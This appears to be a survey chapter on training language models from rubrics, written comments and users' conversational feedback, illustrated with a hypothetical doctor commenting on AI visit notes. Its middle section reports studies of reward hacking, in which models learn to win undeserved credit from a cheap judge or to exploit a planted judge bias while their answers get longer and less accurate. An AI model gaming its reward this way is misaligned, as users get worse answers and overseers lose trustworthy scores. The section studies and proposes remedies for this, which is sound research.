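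The training procedure receives only the total, so the reasons are lost again in this last step. A fourth draft that buried the call and repeated itself would get 0.5, the same as the draft with a missing allergy. A hospital that never wants other strengths to make up for a missing allergy could give any draft that omits one a reward of zero.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, tested this kind of training on questions in medicine and science. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 and calculated the reward as above. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The second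 version did slightly better but is harder to inspect.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on marks from a judge that had no rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

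A smaller experiment compared sources of criteria, with these scores on HealthBench:

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

So a model shown a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful for training as the physicians' own. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, both supplied the rewards during training and graded the results on HealthBench. A model could therefore have scored well by learning what GPT-4o-mini rewards, without giving better medical answers. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this weakness, but it is much smaller.

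*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 402 requests with complicated instructions, using an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria per request. The judge cost about $12 in total. The average score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers did better than using either alone.

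### When the model learns to satisfy the judge

Goodhart's law applies to rubric scores too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, examined how much of the improvement in such scores is real. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the model exploits its reward. The researchers separated two causes, a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves out something important.

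To study the judge's mistakes, they trained copies of a model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge. At intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit the model with meeting, and asked three of the best available models whether it deserved the credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Since GPT-4o-mini was the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, some of the 31% gain reported there probably came from undeserved credit.

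The judge made three types of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. With the visit notes, for example, it might pass a note on "names the task and says when it is due" when the note only names the task. It might assume a reason for the call that the note never gives. Or it might accept "follow up on results" when the criterion was about telephoning the patient. The stronger judge made the same types of mistake in about the same proportions, but only about one-seventh as many.

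Even with a good judge, a model can improve on the rubric while its answers get worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and had the three reference models compare its answers with those of the original model. The reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

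The likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A visit-note model trained this way would produce notes that include everything but make it hard to find the one thing the doctor must do tomorrow.

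HealthBench would be a poor safeguard, because 76.1% of the weight in its physicians' rubrics also rewards responses for including something. The medical model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training.

The finding that the answers got worse rests on the judgments of three language models. All three agreed, but no people took part in the overall comparison. The team trained each version only once. The link between presence criteria and bloated answers is a correlation, and the team says it would have to change the weights to test it.

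In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge a known bias so that they could see when a model began to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight settings. Models that had exploited the bias did worse on tests of the intended task than a model trained without the bias. This is stronger evidence of harm than a falling score from another judge.

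### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a better judge, but a judge that marks every draft at every training step has to be cheap. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their stronger judge at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. They used the cheap judge for training and the stronger one as a check every 20 steps. On hard medical questions from HealthBench, the model's score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

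To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that the model can't count on any one of them being rewarded. All drafts for the same request are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. A variant of the method drops criteria together when they mean nearly the same thing. This fits with *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which describes reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle rubric.

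For the largest model tested, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the highest score during training hardly changed. In science, ordinary training peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropped criteria. Stopping when the stronger judge's score peaks therefore gains more than dropping criteria and continuing to train. The stronger judge also uses a rubric, so neither method helps with faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

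Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the stopping point without a stronger judge. They give the model the rubric, let it answer, and calculate the probability it would have assigned to those answers without the rubric. As the model learns the criteria, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all their runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the three reference models gave their highest score. With the weak judge, the training score never indicated when to stop.

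Other proposals change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that a poor answer can earn full reward on a rubric that a model wrote directly from the request, often because a criterion is too vague. It uses such answers to improve the rubric before training begins. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also revises criteria before training, and describes an earlier system, DR Tulu, that keeps updating them as the model learns. Updating is a natural response to criteria drift, since new outputs bring new faults, but it requires a person or a system to notice those faults.

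### Whose criteria they were

Users could do this noticing, but they have had little part in the work on rubric rewards.

| Study | Source of the criteria | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A model, from doctors' comments | Scoring notes |
| Zhu and colleagues | A model, from end users' comments for one kind of agent and from five authors' comments for the rest | Scoring agents; improving some of them, with the authors' comments only |
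| Shankar and colleagues | A model's suggestions, edited by practitioners | Scoring outputs |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A model, mostly from reference answers; physicians in one comparison | Training |
| *Autorubric* | Experts | Training |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A model, from reference answers | Training |
| Yang and colleagues | An existing collection of model-generated rubrics | Training |

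None of these studies turned comments from a product's users into a reward for training it. The web-browsing agent came closest, but its comments came from researchers. This is a missed opportunity, because Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for what an answer should avoid, and users' complaints contain many of these. A physician who writes a rubric in advance will think of the diagnosis and the allergies, but she is less likely to think of ruling out answers that mention a telephone call only at the end of a long paragraph until she has missed one.

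The developers could turn our doctor's comment into a penalty for any note in which the reader has to search for the next day's task. Before training with this penalty, they would need to test it on notes that doctors had already sorted by whether the task was hard to find, because an LLM judge can miss the fix that a comment asked for.

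## Training a model on the words of the feedback

A rubric turns the doctor's comment into a score before training begins, and many researchers have assumed that some step like this is necessary. More than two decades ago, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be thought of as maximising the total of a single number over time. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this view made sense for robots and games but may not for systems that can read.

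Training needs a numerical loss, but developers don't have to convert feedback into a score first. A language model can use the words directly, either as text it reads before answering or as text it learns to produce. Developers can have a model revise its output according to a comment and train it on the revision. They can have it answer again after reading the comment, then train it to give that answer without the comment. They can also train it to predict the comment, or use comments to train the reward model.

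### Training on a revised note

Few doctors would have time to rewrite notes for the model to imitate, so the earliest of these methods has a language model do the rewriting. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tried this on summaries, with comments the researchers wrote themselves. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) then tried it with thousands of comments from hired annotators.

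Applied to the visit notes, the procedure begins when the model writes a note and the doctor comments on it. A language model receives the transcript, the note and the comment, with an instruction to write a better note that incorporates the comment, and it produces five versions. It then answers yes or no to the question of whether each version incorporates the comment, and the developers keep the version with the highest probability of "yes". Finally, they fine-tune the original model with this loss:

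loss = −log P(revised note | transcript)

The model learns from a transcript paired with a note that opens with the telephone call, and the comment does not appear in the loss. The model should therefore learn to write such notes before anyone complains.

Scheurer and colleagues had a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family summarise Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator described the summary's most important fault in their own words, chose between two other summaries, and wrote an ideal one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on different data and had people compare its summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones.

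| Fine-tuned on | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the model that wrote the first summaries) | 22.5% |
| The model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| Human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| Revisions based on comments | 31.3% |

The revisions beat human-written summaries by 2.4 points, but the standard error of that difference is about as large, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Equal results would still favor using comments, which presumably take less work to write than summaries.

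The annotators' choices between summaries were more useful than any of this material. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on those choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model in the first row. This method beat every fine-tuned model. In a separate comparison, they used the same reward model to pick from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, and people preferred the result to human summaries 50.8% of the time. Comments and preferences therefore seem to contribute different things. However, writing 64 summaries for every request takes a lot of computation.

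The method depends on whether the revisions fix what people complained about, and Scheurer and colleagues had crowd workers check this.

| Summary | Better than the first summary | Fixed the main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without seeing the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with the comment, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with the comment, picked by the model | 69.1% | 57.4% |

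Even among the best revisions, about 43% left the main complaint unfixed. A revised visit note might be shorter and better phrased but still have the call at the end of a long paragraph, and the developers would then train the model to imitate it. Current models would presumably do better. In 2023, only the largest GPT-3 models could follow such comments at all, and when told to remove up to three particular words from a sentence, they got the exact result less than 40% of the time. The check would still be worth repeating on any new set of revisions.

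The source of the comments also mattered. In the 2022 experiment, a model trained on revisions from 100 comments beat the model that wrote the first summaries, but in 2023, 100 comments were not enough. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this is because the researchers' own comments had often stated what the better summary should include, while the annotators' comments varied more. Unlike many of the researchers' comments, the doctor's comment doesn't include a remedy.

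Comments can also be wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that classifies methods by how much of a critique they preserve, warns that models trained with full critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones. If a doctor overlooks an allergy listed in a note and complains that it is missing, the reviser may well add it a second time, and the model is then trained on that note as a good example.

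### Answering again with the comment in view

Chatbot users often complain about an answer and get a better one. Developers could apply ordinary reinforcement learning to these exchanges and reward both answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this mostly improves the second answer. A visit-note model trained this way would move the telephone call up after the doctor complained, but would put the call at the bottom again in the next patient's note.

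Their alternative is RLTF-SD, short for reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation. The model writes a note, receives a comment, and writes a second note with the transcript, the first note and the comment all in view. The procedure then adjusts the model as if it had written the second note straight from the transcript:

advantage = reward for the second note − average reward for the first notes

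update = advantage × gradient of log P(second note | transcript)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the second note more likely. Suppose the model writes four first notes with an average reward of 0.4, then uses comments to write four second notes, each with a reward of 0.9. Each second note has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so training makes all four more likely. If a second note had a reward of only 0.1, its advantage would be −0.3 and training would make it less likely. The earlier method of training on revisions can't make bad revisions less likely in this way, because it only trains the model to imitate the examples it keeps.

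It would be more usual to subtract the average reward for the second notes. In the example, that average is 0.9 and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from comments that had worked every time. This would happen often, because if a second answer is right 95% of the time and the model writes eight per request, all eight are right in about 66% of cases. If the average reward for the first answers is subtracted instead, the update shrinks only as those answers become good.

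Song and colleagues also left out a standard statistical correction. The second note comes from a model that has seen the comment, so an unbiased calculation would multiply each update by the ratio of the note's probability without the comment to its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so if each of 200 tokens were 2% less likely without the comment, it would be 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 0.018. Such ratios vary enormously from note to note. In their experiments, using the ratio made training unstable even when they capped it, so they accepted some bias.

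The learner was a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote all the feedback. The table compares scores on the model's first answer, which it gives without any feedback. Knights and Knaves puzzles require working out who is lying, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and LitBench is a story-writing task that an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with comments in the conversation | RLTF-SD |
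|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| MATH500, best of two training sets | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. On the binary matrix puzzles, just including comments in the conversation worked nearly as well. Another method, Feedback Descent, uses comments to improve text without changing the model's parameters. It barely helped with the puzzles but scored 8.25 on LitBench, much higher than training on rewards alone.

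A comment from a model almost thirty times the learner's size can contain much of the solution, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's ability rather than from the feedback itself. Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the comments mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and RLTF-SD did worse. This shows that the explanations helped, but not that a short complaint from a user would help as much.

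Two other requirements would make the method hard to use in a hospital. It needs comments on answers that the model writes during training, and no doctor will comment on thousands of drafts. It also needs a score for each answer. A program scored the puzzle answers, and an LLM judge scored the stories. The comment helps the model find a better note, but the score still determines how strongly the model learns from that note.

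*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents, whose mistakes may have consequences only many steps later. A language model acting as the critic predicts in words what is likely to follow from an action and explains whether the action was good. The agent revises the action using this critique and is then trained to choose the revised action from the start. For the visit note, such a critic might predict that the doctor will run out of time before she reaches the call. But that would be a prediction of her complaint rather than feedback from her, since the same underlying model produces both the critiques and the agent's actions.

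### Keeping a comment in the prompt

Luo and colleagues also train a model with the comment in view, but a comment stays in the prompt when people use the finished model. In their feedback-conditional policy, the comment comes before the request and the model learns to produce the answer that received it:

loss = −log P(original note | comment, transcript)

The example for our doctor would contain her complaint, the transcript and the faulty note, but no revised note. From many such examples, the model learns which kinds of note get which comments. The developers then put a favourable comment, such as "It has everything, and tomorrow's task comes first," before each new transcript. Nobody needs to have written that exact comment, because the model can combine what it has learned from separate comments about completeness and order.

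With enough data, the trained model should follow this rule:

P(note | transcript, comment) ∝ P(note | transcript) × P(comment | transcript, note)

Suppose the model opens 10% of its notes with the next day's task, and doctors would write the favourable comment on 60% of those notes and on 5% of the rest. Notes that open with the task and get the comment then make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of all notes, and other notes that get the comment make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. With the favourable comment in the prompt, the share of notes that open with the task should therefore rise from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%.

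The method then repeats the process. The model writes new answers with favourable comments in the prompt, receives new comments on those answers, and trains on each answer paired with the comment it received. If a note written under a favourable comment buries the call, the new complaint replaces the compliment in the training example.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback in these experiments, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are average accuracies.

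| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, fixed data | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Best reinforcement learning with scores | 38.4% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, fresh comments | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The method therefore performs about as well as reinforcement learning with scores, on tasks where scores work especially well. The model also learned what the comments meant. When the prompt included a wholly favourable comment, it solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems, compared with 17.1% when the comment was wholly unfavourable. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code.

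Luo and colleagues used scores to prepare the data, although their paper's title describes learning without scalar rewards and no reward appears in the loss. For the fixed data, they chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. A hospital would have to sort its doctors' comments in some similar way.

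Luo and colleagues' comparison of feedback styles is more directly relevant to users. They had GPT-5-nano write each comment twice, once loosely and subjectively, like a user, and once like a professional reviewer. Training on the user-style comments gave a score of 32.8% in mathematics, against 35.3% for the reviewer-style ones under the same settings. The small gap is encouraging, but the same model wrote both versions in one go, so the user-style comments drew on the same information about the answer as the reviewer-style ones. Real users also misread answers, lose interest and complain about other things.

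When the process was repeated, comments that praised conciseness led the model to write shorter answers. Those answers received more comments about being concise, and training on those comments shortened the answers further. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. A few doctors who like brief visit notes could start the same cycle, and the notes would eventually become short enough to leave out a patient's allergy.

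### Predicting the comment

Song and colleagues' other method, RLTF-FM (feedback modelling), makes the comment itself the text that the model learns to write. After the doctor has commented, the model receives the transcript and its own note, with a prompt that asks for a critique, and training raises the probability of her actual words:

prediction loss = −log P(comment | transcript, note)

This is the same calculation as in pre-training, so each word of her comment supplies a small correction. The method adds it to ordinary reinforcement learning:

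objective = expected reward over both answers − λ × prediction loss

The weight λ determines how much the prediction counts.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict complaints helps a model write better notes because the same parameters do both jobs. To predict that the doctor will call something "buried", the model must represent where the tasks are and which are urgent, and it can use that representation when it writes. Rewards give little information while the model still fails most of the time. If it succeeds in a share ε of its attempts, it needs roughly 1/ε attempts to learn reliably in which direction to change. Before training, Llama solved about one binary matrix puzzle in a thousand, so it would need about a thousand attempts to learn this from rewards alone, but each failed attempt can come with a comment to learn from. The mathematical argument applies to a simplified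 model early in training, so it makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

Qwen3-235B again wrote the comments. Feedback modelling did better than self-distillation on the puzzles, scoring 88.0% on Knights and Knaves and 90.5% on shortest path, and it reached 63.6% on MATH500. It did somewhat worse on stories, scoring 8.40 on LitBench. Song and colleagues suggest that comments on puzzles and mathematics are more subjective and so easier to predict. This is odd, because one would expect comments on stories to be more subjective.

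A model trained this way can also comment on its own drafts and revise them when no person is available. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, such models improved their answers more than models that had not been trained to predict comments, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds. The visit-note model could write a draft, predict that the doctor would complain about the call, and move it before she saw the note.

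In this method, the reward trains the model to avoid the faults that comments describe, which predicting the comments does not do by itself. Luo and colleagues tested a related method, critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to critique answers without rewarding good ones. When the model was trained on brief comments from GPT-5-nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that the method can work well when the critiques are detailed and high-quality, which most remarks in a comment box are not.

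### Training a reward model on written critiques

All the methods so far require the language model to interpret free-form criticism. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* observes that the alternative is to assume a reward model can learn to imitate criticism and turn it into scores. Doctors' comments would then help the reward model recognise a buried task in notes that no doctor has seen.

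Many newer reward models write a critique of two outputs before choosing the better one. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the choice matches a human label. Since there are only two choices, a model can match the label for a bad reason, and training then reinforces that reason. For example, it might correctly choose the note with the telephone call at the top, but only because that note sounds friendlier.

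*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with those that people had written for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection. When the models made the right choice, their critiques were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. These are probably overestimates, because a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the annotator's, and an annotator who wrote a sentence or two may have left out other sound reasons.

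The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the reward to take the critique into account:

| Output of the reward model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, critique unlike the human one | 1 |
| Right choice, critique like the human one | 1 + λ |

Here λ is a bonus of at most 1. GPT-5-mini extracts the main points of two critiques and calculates an F1 score, and the critiques count as alike if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose a doctor makes two points, that the call comes too late and that the paragraph is too long. A critique that makes both of these points and one other has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8 and it gets the bonus. If only one of its three points matches, its F1 is 0.4, which is too low. With recall alone, the reward model could get the bonus by listing as many faults as possible, and Wang and colleagues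 report that using recall tended to cause reward hacking.

On 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, this comparison was right 86% of the time. When GPT-5-mini judged the critiques without a human critique to compare them with, it was right only 49% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the human critiques helped a lot.

Most preference data have no written critiques, and most visit notes would have no comments. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus, probably because the model was rewarded in two inconsistent ways. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the examples with critiques to predict the reward, and used its predictions for the rest. They kept updating this second model during training, because its accuracy declined as the reward model's critiques changed.

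The researchers trained reward models on 164,000 preference pairs and tested how often the models chose the better output. The published average for the 7-billion-parameter model is 64.8%, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. However, the seven test scores behind the 64.8% figure average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The model with the bonus still scored higher on all seven tests.

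The difference was larger when the two reward models were used to train a language model. Averaged over four LLM judges, the model trained with the critique-based reward won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, with shorter answers. With asynchronous processing, the extra work lengthened each training step by 26% for the smaller reward model and 17% for one with 32 billion parameters.

HelpSteer3's human annotators, rather than users, wrote the critiques in this case. They also had to choose the better response, because a wrong choice earned no reward however good the critique was. The doctor's comment is about a single note, so it has no label showing which of two versions is better. To use it here, the developers would need a second version of the note and her choice between the two.

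### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model trained on comments about old notes may miss faults that appear only during training, such as opening every note with an invented task. Fresh comments could correct the reward model before the habit spreads. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this kind of updating:

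1. An expert writes detailed feedback on a sample of outputs, and the researchers fine-tune a cheap reward model on it.
2. The language model trains against this reward model for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert writes feedback on a sample of the new outputs.
4. The researchers fine-tune the reward model on the new feedback, and training continues from step 2.

The "expert" in this study was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 gave feedback while Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave feedback while Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. The reward models came from the two weaker models. The expert wrote out its reasoning about each output before scoring it.

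Ye and Benton first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 of them. They treated the result as the best achievable and measured the other methods against it:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

For stories the gap was 39 points, so a method that recovered 80% of it gained about 31 points.

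| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no expert feedback in training | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weaker model fine-tuned on less expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Weaker model fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

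Fine-tuning on the feedback clearly worked better than condensing it into a rubric. For research plans, the rubric was no better than letting the weaker model judge without help. Rewriting the rubric after the first round also helped little, because the reward model's judgement was hard to correct through its prompt once the learner had begun to exploit it.

Ye and Benton then tested whether the words mattered by training a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest version had. The story-writing model began to exploit it within 200 steps in every round. When they instead used only the written feedback, they recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as using both with an equal amount of data. So an expert's comments can train a useful reward model even if the expert never gives a score. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the words, because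 the scores-only model produced a number directly, while the others reasoned in writing first, and some of their robustness may come from that.

These results don't show that users' comments would work equally well. Claude wrote a long assessment of any output on request, including drafts that no user would have received, and its scores for the same story typically varied by only four or five points out of 100. Doctors write a sentence about the note in front of them when they have time, and they disagree with one another. The quantity of feedback may be less of an obstacle, since the smallest version for stories started with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 per round, and Abridge had about 7,700 comments on one section of its notes. The study also measured success by the score from the same Claude model that had supplied the feedback, so it didn't test whether people liked the stories more.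 Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified substitute for an expert, and that they ran each method only once or twice.

### The numbers that remain

All of these methods use a numerical loss, and most also use scores or labels at some other point.

| Method | Who wrote the feedback | Other numbers or labels involved |
|---|---|---|
| Training on revisions | Researchers in 2022, hired annotators in 2023 | In 2023, a model's probability of "yes", to choose the revision |
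| RLTF-SD and RLTF-FM | Qwen3-235B | Rewards from a program or an LLM judge |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Scores from GPT-5-nano, to identify favourable comments |
| Reward model trained on critiques | HelpSteer3's annotators | Human preference labels and the similarity of critiques |
| Reward model updated during training | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | The reward model's scores |

So a model can learn from feedback without a person having to score it. Scheurer and colleagues improved a model using only annotators' comments, before they added any preference labels. Ye and Benton's reward model also learned from feedback without scores, though a machine wrote that feedback. Our doctor could skip the star rating, and her sentence could still change the model's parameters.

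In these methods, a language model usually interprets what she meant by "buried" when it revises the note or judges whether two critiques make the same point. Developers would be wise to read many of the revisions or critiques to check that interpretation, because none of these experiments used comments from people who needed the output for their own work.

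## Learning from what users say in ordinary conversations

People who need a chatbot's output for their own work often comment on it during the conversation. If the visit-note software had a chat window, our doctor might type "No, put tomorrow's call at the top." Naturally occurring feedback consists of reactions like this, which users give without being asked to rate anything.

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort the feedback users give in ordinary conversations into five categories and count the first four as negative. The visit note examples are hypothetical.

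| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "I meant a list of my tasks, then the history." |
| Correction | Points out an error and explains it or how to fix it | "No, put tomorrow's call at the top." |
| Complaint without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's not right." |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have made clear | "Is the call tomorrow or next week?" |
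| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms the answer | "Great, thanks." |

Our doctor's original comment would fit two categories. "It has everything" is praise, and the rest is a correction, because she explains what is wrong even though she doesn't suggest a fix.

One researcher read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and kept 223 after removing those that were offensive or not in English. These 223 contained 101 cases of feedback, in 77 conversations. There were 37 rephrasings and 24 requests for clarification, but only nine cases of praise. Users have more practical reason to correct a model than to thank it, because correcting it helps them get a better answer.

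### Finding feedback in chat logs

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model extract the feedback. They gave it descriptions of the five categories, along with examples, and told it to quote each passage of feedback and name its category. A short program then discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages, which removed invented feedback.

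The model, Mixtral-8x7B, marked 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations. Of these, 58 matched one of the 101 human-labelled cases, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. It chose the right category for only 38 of those 58. Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral treated the second question as a request for clarification, while the human annotator treated it as a new request.

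The team ran this method on the whole collection and obtained 173,859 examples. If the precision was the same there, a person would have marked only about 75,000 of them as feedback.

Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even for the same data. WildChat is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify users' messages in WildChat. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction anywhere in a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a small sample labelled by hand.

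| Study | Share of WildChat with feedback |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 18% of follow-up messages |
| Jin and colleagues | 38% of follow-up messages |
| Shi and colleagues | 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 of 34 second messages; 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each team separated feedback from new requests. The teams also disagree on which feedback is positive. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as mild approval because they see it as a sign of engagement, but a question about when the call is due would be negative feedback in the five-category scheme.

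### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages were feedback, nearly all of it negative. This finding has limited generality because 75 of the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat.

The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. For requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers, first given only the request and then given the old answer and the user's complaint as well. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 conversations with answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests. GPT-4 graded the answers, and higher scores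 are better.

| Trained on (WildChat data) | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unstated may follow those requests less closely. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini was given the old answer only when it was also given the complaint. Most old answers came from weaker models, and GPT-4o-mini may have kept too much of them.

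A reward model also compared the two kinds of answer. Given only the original request, it rated the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Given the complaint as well, it did so in 48% and 44%. The result therefore depended heavily on whether the reward model was given the complaint, but even with it, the model rated the answers written with the complaint higher in fewer than half of cases.

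### The case against the judges

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is a good signal and that evaluation is biased against it. They had a model revise a faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Both revisions started from that answer, so this comparison isolates the effect of feedback better than the earlier one.

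They used two kinds of data. For the first, Gemini 3 Flash took strong answers to 500 difficult requests, planted one error in each answer, and wrote a short, casual user message explaining how to fix it. In one example, it deleted the condition from a database command, so the command would erase every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. The second kind was 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations.

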